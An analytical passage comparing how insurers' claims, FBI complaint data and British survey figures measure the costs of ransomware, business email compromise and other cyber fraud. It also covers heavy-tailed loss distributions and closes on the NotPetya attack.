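Terms such as "VPN" add to the confusion, because many companies run their VPN on the firewall. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) asked victims where attacks began when they involved an exploit, stolen credentials or guessed passwords, and 8% named a VPN while 21% named a firewall.

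Applying each insurer's account of ransomware to Coalition's costs shows how much depends on this one question.

| Account of how ransomware begins | Ransomware that begins with deception | Social engineering's share of Coalition's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| At-Bay | 0% (counting only email) | 31% |
| Chubb | 41% | 51% |
| Coalition | at most 62% | at most 61% |
| Resilience | at least 80% (by cost) | at least 70% |

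The best estimate for Coalition's policyholders is between 31% and 61%, because Coalition's own evidence should count most. Resilience's figure comes from much larger firms, and At-Bay's comes from a year when one group dominated, so neither applies easily to Coalition's policyholders.

Some decisions don't require a narrower range. A second proof of identity at login can stop an intruder with a stolen password, whether the password came from a phishing page or from malware. A company deciding whether to buy that protection can therefore add up all the losses that involve a stolen password without knowing how many began with deception. The protection helps less against an exploit or a caller who persuades the help desk to register a new phone. The range would matter a great deal if the company were choosing between staff training and faster patching.

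### How company size changes the cost

An average across all policyholders mostly reflects small companies, because insurers sell far more policies to them. Coalition and Chubb both break down their 2025 figures by policyholders' yearly revenue.

| Insurer and policyholders' revenue | Claims per 100 policies | Average claim | Expected loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, under $25 million | 1.21 | $77,000 | $930 |
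| Chubb (US), under $100 million | 1.39 | $142,000 | $2,000 |
| Coalition, over $100 million | 5.72 | $268,000 | $15,300 |
| Chubb (US), $100–999 million | 5.22 | $759,000 | $39,600 |
| Chubb (US), $1 billion or more | 9.95 | $4.4 million | $441,000 |

A company with over $1 billion in revenue has an expected loss more than 200 times that of a small Chubb client, because its claims are about seven times as frequent and each costs about 31 times as much. For companies of roughly similar size, Coalition and Chubb report about the same claim frequency, but Chubb's average claim costs nearly three times as much as Coalition's.

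Part of the difference may be legal. Chubb attributes the rise in its American claim costs to business interruption and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. Its mid-sized and large clients in Europe and Britain make claims much less often, mainly, it says, because such lawsuits are absent there. Its small clients there make claims about as often as small American ones. Coalition's figures mix American policyholders with those in four other countries. Claims data therefore partly reflect how easy it is to sue a company, whether or not there was an attack. At Coalition, 72% of privacy allegations cited a 1967 California wiretapping law, which lawyers now apply to website tracking tools.

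Accounting methods also affect these averages. At-Bay's average ransomware claim cost $508,000, nearly double Coalition's. But At-Bay also reports that claims with a payment for business interruption averaged $510,000, that those without one averaged $168,000, and that about one claim in three involved such a payment. Those figures work out to an average of about $282,000, close to Coalition's. The $508,000 probably includes At-Bay's projection of how much unfinished claims will eventually cost. Its method allows for this because bills keep arriving after an attack. For example, class actions followed 6% of its ransomware claims from 2023 and 2024, often months after the attack.

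Claims pooled from many insurers give a broader view, but they are also weighted towards small firms. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* contains 10,402 claims, of which 41% came from organisations with less than $50 million in revenue and only about 2% from those with more than $2 billion. The organisation's size was unknown for another 32%. The study's average incident cost was $264,000 for small and mid-sized enterprises and $10.3 million for larger companies, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2025). Ransomware and BEC were the top causes of loss, with 2,675 and 1,864 claims.

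### Losses that never become claims

Policyholders pay each loss themselves up to a set amount, called a deductible or self-insured retention, so the insurer pays nothing on smaller losses. In the first half of 2026, only 3.4% of Resilience's claims had an incurred loss. Some of the others may have been false alarms or may still develop into losses. Many were lawsuits over website tracking, which Resilience says clients typically settle within their retention. The insurer's loss totals leave out these settlements, even though clients pay for them.

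Business interruption insurance usually covers losses only after a waiting period, which works like a deductible measured in time. In 2026, an attack took the teaching platform Canvas offline and disrupted thousands of educational institutions at a critical point in the academic year. Resilience received no business interruption claims for it because the outage was shorter than the usual waiting period, though the attack did lead to claims for data theft and extortion.

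Claims data can understate the largest losses because insurers pay only up to the policy limit. At-Bay's largest business interruption claim was $5 million, exactly the policyholder's limit, and At-Bay thinks the real loss was probably much higher. If losses have a heavy tail, a few capped claims can matter a great deal. In one group of smaller firms, payouts covered nearly 70% of incident costs overall, according to the Geneva Association.

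#### Fraud and the crime policy

These gaps matter especially for fraud, because cyber insurance often doesn't cover it in full. Many cyber insurers expect a separate crime policy to pay for fraudulent transfers, according to Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026). Standard crime policies may also exclude them unless the company buys an additional clause. Some of these clauses apply only if employees confirm changes to bank details through a separate call or email.

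The criminal's request therefore helps determine which insurer records the loss. Hinton (2026) explains in *Voice Phishing Is Now The Second Most Common Way In* that a phone call that leads to ransomware usually becomes a cyber claim, whereas a call that redirects a payment may fall under the crime policy, often with a lower limit. In one case, a new employee changed a supplier's bank details after receiving a false email, and the company lost more than $100,000. Chubb reimbursed the company under its cyber policy because it had bought an additional clause for cybercrime. Without that clause, the loss would not have appeared in Chubb's cyber claims.

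Comparing fraud with ransomware using only cyber claims will therefore tend to understate the cost of fraud. The size of the gap is hard to estimate because none of these reports include crime insurers' payments.

#### Stolen money that comes back

Insurers also recover some stolen money by asking banks to freeze it before criminals move it. At-Bay's clients lost an average of $285,000 per theft, but the average fraud claim cost $123,000. Recoveries probably explain most of the difference. At-Bay recovered $56 million in 2025 and reports a recovery rate of 42%, which would reduce the average loss to about $165,000. Deductibles and limits could account for the rest. Of the clients who alerted At-Bay within three days, 70% got at least some money back, compared with 28% of those who waited between 15 and 30 days.

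Coalition recovered money in 32% of transfer fraud claims, with an average of $202,000 per successful recovery, or about $65,000 when averaged over all such claims. If its average fraud loss of $141,000 excludes recovered money, criminals took an average of about $206,000 per fraud. The expected loss per policy before recoveries would then be about $864, almost the same as ransomware's $870.

Which figure to use depends on the decision. A company that has insurance and reports quickly can reasonably use the lower figure to compare threats. A government that wants to reduce the income of criminal groups, or that worries about victims who have no one to press the bank for their money, should start from the money stolen. In one of Resilience's cases, a finance chief wired money after an online meeting in which criminals used cloned voices of the chief executive and a lawyer. Resilience recovered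 the full amount, so the fraud may have added nothing to Resilience's losses even though it succeeded.

#### Victims without insurance

Companies without insurance don't appear in claims data. Chris Collier, a vice president of claims at Chubb, said in Insurance Business' *Mid-market cyber severity has tripled even as claims fall* that attacks can be crippling for small and mid-sized businesses that lack suitable cover. There is little reason to think uninsured companies lose the same amount as insured ones. They may have weaker security and no specialist to call, in which case their losses would be higher than the insurers' averages. The data also leave out private individuals whom criminals trick into sending their savings, because these policies cover organisations.

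### How insurers shape their own data

Insurers select and advise their customers, which affects the claims they later receive. A security adviser at Resilience said that every client understands it needs multi-factor authentication, but few know how many of their most powerful accounts have it. The share of Resilience's clients that report keeping backups an attacker can't alter rose from 79.9% to 85.2% in a year, and Resilience thinks this is part of the reason extortion claims are so rare. A company with neither protection would probably have more ransomware attacks and costlier recoveries than the claims suggest.

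Chubb scans its policyholders' systems and warns those with severe, exploitable flaws. Such flaws accounted for nearly 22% of its ransomware incidents in 2022 and about 9% in 2025, a fall that Chubb links to its warnings. Over roughly the same period, exploits became the most common way into the organisations in Verizon's data. If the warnings work, exploits rank low in Chubb's data because somebody is already spending money to prevent them, and a company that stopped patching because of the low ranking would lose that protection.

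The scans also cover customers who had no incident, so insurers can compare them with those who did, which breach investigators can't do. Coalition found that businesses with a VPN login page open to the public internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident as those without one, and businesses with exposed remote desktop software were three to eight times as likely. Closing the login page might not cut the risk by the same amount, because companies that leave one open may be careless in other ways.

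The insurers' reports are also marketing. Coalition uses its claims report to promote "Active Insurance", which combines a policy with security tools and help during an attack. It emphasises that 64% of closed claims cost the policyholder nothing out of pocket, but this covers only what policyholders paid, and the total losses may still have been large. At-Bay sells a round-the-clock monitoring service and reports that none of the service's customers filed an Akira claim in 2025. It doesn't give the number of customers alongside that claim, so a reader can't tell how many attacks to expect without the service. If there were only 50 customers, they would probably have filed no Akira claims anyway.

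At-Bay's comparison among victims has a similar weakness. All the companies that avoided encryption by Akira had round-the-clock monitoring, but At-Bay doesn't report how many monitored companies Akira encrypted anyway. Insurers do have a strong reason to find out which protections work, because they pay when protections fail.

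## What victims report to police and in surveys

Anyone can complain to the police, insured or not, so complaints cover many losses that never reach a cyber insurer. In 2025, the FBI's complaint center, IC3, received 1,008,597 complaints. Reported losses totaled $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before.

### Where the reported money goes

The FBI publishes the number of complaints and the total loss for each type of crime. Dividing the total loss by the number of complaints gives the average loss per complaint.

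| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
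| Data breach at an organisation | 3,963 | $435 million | $109,800 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,400 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

Investment fraud made up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. Most of that money, $7.2 billion, went to fake cryptocurrency investments. The scammer typically makes contact through a text message, a social media site or a dating app, moves the conversation to a private messaging service, and introduces the victim to a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits, which persuade the victim to send more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands "taxes" and fees, then disappears.

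The first five types in the table all depend on deceiving somebody, and together they account for about 75% of losses. The FBI's broader category, cyber-enabled fraud, accounts for 85%, but it includes extortion, where the criminal may rely on a threat instead of a lie. The types the FBI groups as cyber threats (botnets, data breaches, malware, ransomware and SIM swapping) add up to $518 million, or 2.5%. Ransomware alone is 0.15%, although it made up about half of the expected loss per policy at the insurer Coalition.

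Complaints that the FBI tagged as mentioning cryptocurrency had losses of $11.4 billion, and those tagged as mentioning AI had losses of $893 million.

### How much the ransomware figure leaves out

As in the distributor's case, the FBI's ransomware total normally leaves out most of what an attack costs. It also excludes attacks that victims report directly to an FBI field office instead of through IC3, as a large company in an emergency may well prefer to do.

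The average loss per ransomware complaint was about $9,000, while Coalition's average ransomware claim was $269,000. If each of the 3,611 complaints had involved a loss that large, the total would be about $970 million instead of $32 million, still only a third of the losses from business email compromise and a ninth of those from investment fraud. Ransomware losses would match those from investment fraud if there were about 32,000 attacks of that size, nine times the number of complaints.

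That could be true, since many ransomware victims don't file complaints and the largest attacks cost far more than Coalition's average. The estimated £300 million loss at Marks & Spencer was more than ten times IC3's ransomware total for the year. But many victims of investment fraud don't file either. The complaints are therefore fairly good evidence that fraud costs Americans more than ransomware does, but they are a very poor measure of the difference.

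### Losses outside the insurance system

Cyber insurance claims leave out private individuals, many of whom lose large sums. Victims aged 60 or over reported losses of $7.7 billion to IC3, 37% of the total, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Their average loss was about $38,000, compared with $5,000 for people in their twenties. The age group's reported losses rose about 60% in a year, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Some of that rise could come from more victims filing complaints rather than from more fraud, but the totals don't show how much.

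Business email compromise also affects individuals and governments. In March 2025, a senior citizen in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company, and wired over $1.3 million to an account used by criminals. IC3 asked the banks to freeze the account. Its owner was also a fraud victim, whom scammers had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier complaint, the receiving bank questioned the payment, and the city's bank recalled it.

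DSIT found that 47% of British businesses had some insurance against cyber risks, and only about half of those said they would tell their insurer about an attack. Losses at the remaining businesses, roughly three quarters of the total, are likely to be missing from any claims data.

### Who files a complaint

IC3 counts only the crimes that people report to it. Its totals would rank crimes correctly only if victims of different crimes were about equally likely to report them, and there are good reasons to think they aren't.

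Some victims don't report a crime because they don't know that they are victims. In Operation Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are sending money to cryptocurrency scams and warns them. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. The percentage is high partly because the operation looks for scams in progress, and many of those people would have found out when they tried to withdraw their money.

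Shame also keeps some victims from reporting. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI writes that shame, fear and confusion often prevent victims from asking for help, so the true number of cases is presumably much higher. Recorded losses are small, about $44 million among victims who gave their age, and those under 20 lost an average of $115. A ranking by financial loss would put sextortion near the bottom, and better reporting wouldn't move it far, because most of the harm isn't financial. Financial fraud also harms victims in ways that losses don't measure. In Operation Level Up, the FBI referred 38 of the people it contacted to specialists for suicide intervention.

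Victims have the strongest reason to file a report when they might get their money back. In 2025 IC3 tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze 58% of the money. A company that has just wired a payment to the wrong account has much more reason to contact IC3 than someone who deleted a suspicious email, though many people report such emails anyway.

The FBI's totals combine complaints about attempts with complaints about losses. The FBI defines phishing as the use of unsolicited messages that request personal details or passwords, so a message that fooled nobody still counts. This is probably why phishing, the most common crime type, has one of the smallest average losses. Each complaint also has only one crime type, so the loss from a phishing email that leads to a false invoice will probably be counted under business email compromise, which lowers the average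 for phishing further.

Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025. Criminals may have sent fewer messages, filters may have caught more of them, or people may have stopped reporting them. The complaint data don't show which of these happened.

#### What a stated loss means

The loss figures start as victims' own statements. A victim of a fake trading platform might report the amount they paid in, or the balance shown on the screen, which includes profits that never existed. IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate", assign the crime type and adjust the loss, which should remove some of these errors. They also try to avoid counting a loss twice when someone files more than once. The FBI warns that both the crime type and the loss can change as an investigation develops.

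Analysts assign the categories, which makes them more consistent than if victims chose them. But analysts can only work with what the victim wrote, and a victim who knows the money is gone may not know how the criminal got into the email account.

#### How much goes unreported

Complaint systems miss victims who never report, and CyberScoop describes their number as unknown. Surveys can include them. DSIT found that 40% of British businesses that noticed an attack told someone outside the organisation about the most disruptive one. Excluding those that told only their IT provider, 26% of this group told a bank or card company, 9% told Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting service, and 6% told the police. At most about 6% of the affected businesses (15% of 40%) therefore told either Action Fraud or the police.

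Scaling up police figures with that percentage would be a mistake. Dividing the FBI's $17.7 billion of cyber-enabled fraud by 6% would give almost $300 billion, but the 6% mostly describes phishing emails that cost the recipient nothing. Of the businesses that told nobody, 72% said the attack wasn't significant enough. Victims probably report large thefts much more often, but some still don't, and not always by choice. One in ten of the businesses that told nobody didn't know whom to tell, and one small charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice told DSIT's interviewers it hadn't known it had to report the fraud.

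### How one answer can become $10 billion

Surveys reach people who never file a complaint, but their estimates of financial losses can be unreliable. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that most estimates of national cybercrime losses came from the answers of a handful of people.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 of a country's 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so every dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Suppose 20 respondents had money stolen online. Nineteen lost $500 each, and one lost $50,000.

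19 × $500 × 200,000 = $1.9 billion

1 × $50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

One person would account for 84% of the survey's $11.9 billion estimate of national losses. If that person had really lost $5,000 and the interviewer typed an extra zero, the correct estimate would be $2.9 billion. If one of the other nineteen victims forgot about the theft, the estimate would fall by only $0.1 billion. Florêncio and Herley argue that errors in people's answers push such estimates upwards, because a loss can't be below zero but an answer can be too high by any amount.

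The estimate can be wrong even if everybody answers accurately. Suppose one adult in 2,000 really did lose $50,000, making the true national loss $6.9 billion. A sample of 1,000 would contain no such person about 61% of the time, giving an estimate of around $1.9 billion, and exactly one about 30% of the time, giving an estimate of around $11.9 billion. Almost no survey of this size would come close to the right answer. Chance can therefore make an estimate far too low, while false or mistaken answers tend to make it too high.

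Two answers can more than triple a survey's estimate of losses. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, surveyed about 5,000 people about identity theft and estimated losses of $15.6 billion. It had discarded two respondents' answers, one because the crime wasn't identity theft and the other because it didn't fit the rest of the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion, for a total of about $53 billion, which is close to the FTC's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. That may be a coincidence, or the other surveys may have kept similar answers.

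#### Surveys of rare crimes

The problem gets worse when few people have experienced the crime. One survey in the paper covered 4,000 people and found that 4.25% had suffered identity theft. It attributed 1.7% of those cases, or about three, to phishing.

Victims may also be more willing than others to take part in surveys. If half of all victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else does, the national estimate will be about five times too high. People who invent answers inflate the estimate too. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% invent answers, up to half of the reported cases could be false. A larger sample wouldn't fix either problem, because it would include more of both groups.

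Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the mean loss with the median to measure how concentrated losses are. For wealth in the United States, the mean is about four times the median, which they consider concentrated enough to require special sampling. The mean loss among victims is six times the median in the invented survey, and it was almost ten times the median in an early set of IC3 complaints. They advise readers to discard any estimate published without a median or other measure of concentration, and they concluded that readers could place "no faith whatever" in the surveys they examined.

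Adam Shostack, a security specialist, had already written in a book with Andrew Stewart that security surveys were too flawed to serve as evidence. In Shostack + Friends' *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), he welcomed the paper but wanted a small exception for some surveys. The case for an exception is strongest where a survey asks whether something happened, because each respondent counts as one yes or one no and a single extreme answer can't dominate the result.

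### What Britain's official survey can measure

DSIT's latest survey questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses of all sizes, as well as charities and educational institutions. In the past year, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack. Phishing affected 38% of businesses, impersonation of the organisation or its staff 12%, viruses and other malware 7%, and ransomware 1%. The margin of error for a figure near 50% is 2.6 percentage points, so phishing was well ahead of the other types.

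The 38% includes businesses whose staff only received fraudulent emails. DSIT counts phishing as a crime only if an employee engaged with the message or the sender aimed it at that organisation, and by this definition 18% of businesses were victims. The survey also counts only the attacks that businesses notice. The share reporting any attack had fallen from 50% to 43% the year before, and DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) attributed this mainly to fewer micro and small businesses identifying phishing. Better filters or less attentive staff could explain the fall.

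Unlike most claims data, the survey includes near misses. A large travel company told interviewers that callers "nearly got away with half a million pounds" after spending a year researching one person. The case is useful evidence of what attackers are now willing to do.

#### Costs without a national total

In this edition, DSIT replaced mean costs with medians and percentiles because a few large answers can distort a mean, which is essentially Florêncio and Herley's objection. DSIT's technical report also advises against using the cost figures to calculate a total for the British economy.

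| Crimes in the past year | Share of businesses | Median cost per victim | Cost exceeded by one victim in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cybercrime, including phishing | 19% | £0 | £500 |
| Cybercrime other than phishing | 3% | £250 | £5,000 |
| Fraud that followed a cyberattack | 3% | £110 | £12,000 |

DSIT counts fraud separately from cybercrime, so the last row isn't part of the first. A typical victim lost little or nothing in all three groups. The expensive frauds cost more than twice as much as the expensive cases of hacking, ransomware and other non-phishing cybercrime, which agrees with the FBI's finding that deception causes most of the losses. But this comparison relies on 71 victims of fraud and 63 of non-phishing cybercrime, so about seven answers in each group determine the last column. Victims said phishing had made the crime possible in 45% of the frauds, and they named an attack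 on their online bank account in 40%. DSIT doesn't know how accurately victims could identify the cause.

These median costs are more reliable than a mean, but a company can't calculate its expected loss from them. A median of £0 also doesn't mean that phishing is harmless, since a rare £1 million theft that began with a phishing email would leave the median unchanged.

#### Counts that still depend on a few answers

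DSIT still extrapolates the number of crimes. It estimates that British businesses experienced 5.19 million cybercrimes in a year, all but about 70,000 of them phishing. It multiplies the number of businesses that were victims, 267,000, by a mean of about 19 crimes each, although the median victim had only three.

The 5% of victims that reported 100 or more crimes, about 25 businesses in the sample, account for at least a quarter of the total and possibly as much as four-fifths. In the previous survey, interviewers couldn't enter a number above 999, and 12 respondents had tried to give one. DSIT has now raised the limit to 9,999. An average respondent represents about 670 businesses, so one who gave the maximum would add 6.7 million crimes, more than the entire published estimate. The higher limit lets firms with many attacks answer truthfully, but it also means a careless guess can distort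 the total more.

DSIT warns that these totals have a wide margin of error and that outliers can skew the mean. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* judged the statistics clear and insightful overall, but found that DSIT should communicate their uncertainty more clearly. For ranking threats, the survey's percentages are much more reliable than the 5.19 million total.

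#### The missing large losses

The survey is least able to capture the biggest attacks. Its sample contains only 155 businesses with 250 or more employees, and few companies of that size suffer an attack that costs millions in any one year. DSIT also suspects that organisations with serious incidents are less willing to take part, although it has no direct evidence of this. If it is right, the survey's cost estimates are too low, the opposite of the bias in Florêncio and Herley's example, where victims are over-eager to respond.

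Florêncio and Herley describe how the US Federal Reserve handles the same problem in its survey of household wealth. It adds a sample of very rich households, because a random sample would contain too few of them. DSIT already interviews more medium and large businesses than a random sample would include. But size is only a rough guide to whether a company has had a costly attack, and no public register lists the companies that have. Insurers' files are probably the closest substitute, even though policy limits cut off the largest losses.

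## How loss sizes are distributed

The largest losses make up much of the total cost, but random surveys include few of them, and insurers' files record them only up to the policy limit. In most collections of cyber losses, the average is many times the typical loss. Expected loss depends on the average, so a ranking of threats by expected loss can rest on a few extreme events.

### Typical and average losses

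The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), reviewed studies of what a cyber incident costs, including a 2016 study by Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the think tank RAND, and a 2020 study by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The table adds newer figures, for 2015 to 2024, from the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025).

| Study | Source of the losses | Median | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
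|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetDiligence, 2018 | Insurance claims | $61,000 | $604,000 | 10 |
| Cyentia Institute, 2025 | Public records | $603,000 | $14 million | 23 |
| Romanosky, 2016 | Public records | $250,000 | $7.8 million | 31 |
| Cyentia Institute, 2020 | Public records | $196,000 | $19.1 million | 97 |

Romanosky had costs for only 921 of the roughly 12,000 incidents that the data company Advisen had gathered from public sources. Those costs total about $7.2 billion, including $750 million from a single incident. Cyentia's 2020 study used about twice as many cases from the same database. Its median loss was lower than Romanosky's, but its mean was more than twice as high, probably because it included at least one loss of over $1 billion.

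CISA concluded that the mean represents cyber losses poorly because extreme values affect it so strongly. The median is more useful to a company that wants to know what an ordinary incident would cost. An insurer or government estimating total losses still needs the mean, even though it is less reliable than the median. Multiplying Romanosky's 921 cases by the median loss gives $230 million, about 3% of their actual cost.

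The same problem appears in insurance data. According to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026), the insurance broker Willis puts the average ransomware loss at $5.3 million and the largest at more than $500 million. One loss of $500 million adds $500,000 to the average of 1,000 claims. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which covers about 38,000 paid claims in the United States, gives a median of $83,000. One claim in ten exceeded $920,000, and one in forty exceeded $5 million. Verizon says the mean would be in the seven figures, at least 12 times the median, but leaves it out so that language models won't repeat it.

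Still, cyber losses are not unusually large by business standards. Romanosky found that incidents generally cost companies less than fraud, theft, corruption or bad debt, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). He estimated that a typical incident costs about 0.4% of a company's yearly revenue, according to the security news site OODA Loop. Daniel Woods of Coalition and Rainer Böhme reviewed the research in 2021 and also concluded that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional.

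### The Pareto formula

The simplest description of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. Above some minimum loss *m*, the proportion of events that cost more than *x* is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

The exponent *a* determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses above $10 million are a hundredth as common as losses above $1 million if *a* is 2, and a tenth as common if *a* is 1.

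When *a* is greater than 1, the average of all losses above any threshold is a/(a − 1) times that threshold. The overall mean is therefore m × a/(a − 1). The costliest fraction *p* of events begins at a loss of m × p^(−1/a), so their average is p^(−1/a) times the overall mean. Multiplying by *p*, their share of the events, gives their share of the money:

share of all losses = p^(1 − 1/a)

| Exponent a | Share of losses from the costliest 1% of events | Average loss above a threshold |
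|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 1.5 times the threshold |
| 2 | 10% | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 3 times |
| 1.2 | 46% | 6 times |

As the last column shows, a threshold is a poor substitute for an average. Pain and Romanosky give $28 million as the average loss in the costliest tenth of incidents in 2024, while in the Cyentia Institute's data the costliest tenth begins at $28.5 million. The average loss above that threshold would be about $86 million if *a* were 1.5 and $171 million if it were 1.2.

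When *a* is 1 or less, the mean does not exist. Any real collection of losses still has an average, but it never settles as more events are added, because eventually a single loss exceeds most of the earlier ones combined. If *a* is 0.7, collecting ten times as many events typically multiplies the total loss by about 27, and so the average by about 2.7. Actual losses can't be infinite, since a company has only so much to lose. But if that limit is far larger than any recorded loss, the records aren't enough to determine the average.

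Some real losses seem to roughly follow a power law. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined about 100 of the largest cyber incidents since 2015 and found a median loss of $47 million. Of these incidents, 28% cost more than $100 million and 5% more than $1 billion, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive. A power law has a constant exponent, and the exponent here is 0.77 between $47 million and $100 million and 0.75 between $100 million and $1 billion. However, the $1 billion figure is based on only five companies.

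### Lognormal or power law

One of the first studies of real incidents found an exponent below 1. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 incidents from 2000 to 2008, mainly in the United States, in which personal records were lost or stolen. The number of people affected followed a power law above about 70,000, with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The pattern was the same in early and late years, and for businesses, schools, government bodies and medical organisations.

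Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different result using 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015. They fitted more than 20 distributions to breaches of all sizes, and a statistical test rejected every one except the lognormal. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Lognormal distributions often arise when something grows by a percentage of its current size, as companies do, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that the number of records a company can lose grows with the company.

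A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, unlike a power law with a low exponent, but that mean can be far above the median. The median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records, while the fitted curve has a mean of about 680,000.

Edwards and colleagues say the earlier power law is indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal. A lognormal tail gets gradually steeper, while a power law keeps the same slope. With their figures for malicious breaches, the lognormal behaves like a power law with an exponent of about 0.45 at 70,000 records and about 1 at 80 million. An exponent of 0.7 falls between these, so it is hard to tell from a few hundred breaches which curve is right.

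The lognormal and power-law curves diverge for breaches larger than any in the data. Edwards and colleagues estimated a 25.7% chance of a malicious breach of at least 80 million records in the three years from September 2015. In 2017 Yahoo revealed that a 2013 breach had affected 3 billion accounts. The fitted lognormal gives roughly a 0.3% chance of a breach that large in the same three years. A power law with an exponent of 0.7 and the same number of breaches above 70,000 records gives about 2%, or seven times as much. One breach doesn't show which curve is right, especially as Yahoo's accounts were spread around the world.

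#### From records to money

Both studies counted records, and the cost per record isn't constant. Edwards and colleagues compared a flat rate of $201 per record with a model in which cost grows more slowly than the number of records. For a breach of 80 million records, the flat rate gives $16 billion and the second model gives about $2.1 billion. Under the second model, a tail exponent of 0.7 for records becomes about 0.9 for dollars. The mean exists only if the exponent is above 1, and 0.9 is close enough to 1 that the uncertainty in the original estimate leaves open whether it does.

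Later studies measured losses directly in money. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, took losses from a database of companies' operational failures and modeled the extreme ones separately. They used a method called peaks over threshold, in which the analyst chooses a high threshold, fits a heavy-tailed curve to the losses above it, and fits a different curve to the rest, which they call the "cyber risks of daily life". This avoids fitting one curve to all losses, but the result depends on the threshold chosen.

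Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, compared three large databases and concluded that in most cases neither the mean nor the variance of losses exists. But only 5,789 of the 111,253 incidents in their largest database had a known financial loss, and these may not resemble the rest if large losses are more likely to become public.

Verizon's insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on incidents being publicized. One claim in ten exceeds $920,000. A lognormal distribution matching that figure and the median predicts that one in forty would exceed about $3.3 million, but the actual figure is $5 million, so the tail is heavier than a single lognormal would have.

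Mixing small and large companies explains part of this. Among companies with less than $25 million in revenue, one claim in forty costs about 26 times the median or more. Among those with more than $250 million, the multiple is about 78. A small company can therefore plan for a fairly predictable range of losses, although it may be unable to afford them. A large company should test its plans against both curves.

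### Whether losses have grown

A heavy tail also makes trends hard to see. The security company Symantec reported that the number of exposed records rose 493% from 2012 to 2013. One breach in that count was first reported at 200 million records and later corrected to 3.1 million, which lowers the increase to 282%. When Edwards and colleagues simulated years of breaches with no underlying trend, increases of that size still occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year changes. They found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches from 2005 to 2015.

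Eling and colleagues corrected for incidents that become public years late and found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades. Losses overall did not become significantly larger, because many of the additional incidents were small, but the tail of the loss distribution for malicious incidents became heavier.

The Cyentia Institute reports a much bigger change, a 15-fold rise in the median loss after inflation, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. The $2.9 million figure is the end of a trend line, and the median for 2015 to 2024 as a whole is $603,000. The median claim in Verizon's data rose far less, by 80%, from about $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, while prices rose 23%.

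Some of the disagreement comes from the mix of incidents. In Cyentia's data, the median ransomware loss rose 20-fold to $3.2 million, while the median for accidental disclosures and insider misuse fell by 95% to $6,900. A database that includes more small disclosures, perhaps because new laws require companies to report them, will show slower growth in losses even if every ransomware attack costs more. Extreme losses don't all follow the same trend either. The cutoff for the costliest tenth of system intrusions fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024. For a decision about ransomware, the trend in ransomware losses is more useful than any overall figure.

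### One attack, many victims: NotPetya

These formulas describe the size of a single loss, not how many losses can happen together, which matters just as much to an insurer. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance of an attack in a year. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If one shared weakness causes all of them, it can expect 1,000 claims in about one year out of 100 and none in the others. The average is ten claims a year in both cases, but an insurer with only enough money for 20 would go bankrupt in the year with 1,000.

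NotPetya came close to the second case. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. Once inside a network, it spread by itself through a flaw in Windows, using an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch three months earlier, but NotPetya also copied passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the files.

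The attack spread beyond Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, the food company Mondelez and a subsidiary of FedEx. The US government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. Cybersecurity Dive lists five companies with losses of over $1 billion, including Merck and FedEx.

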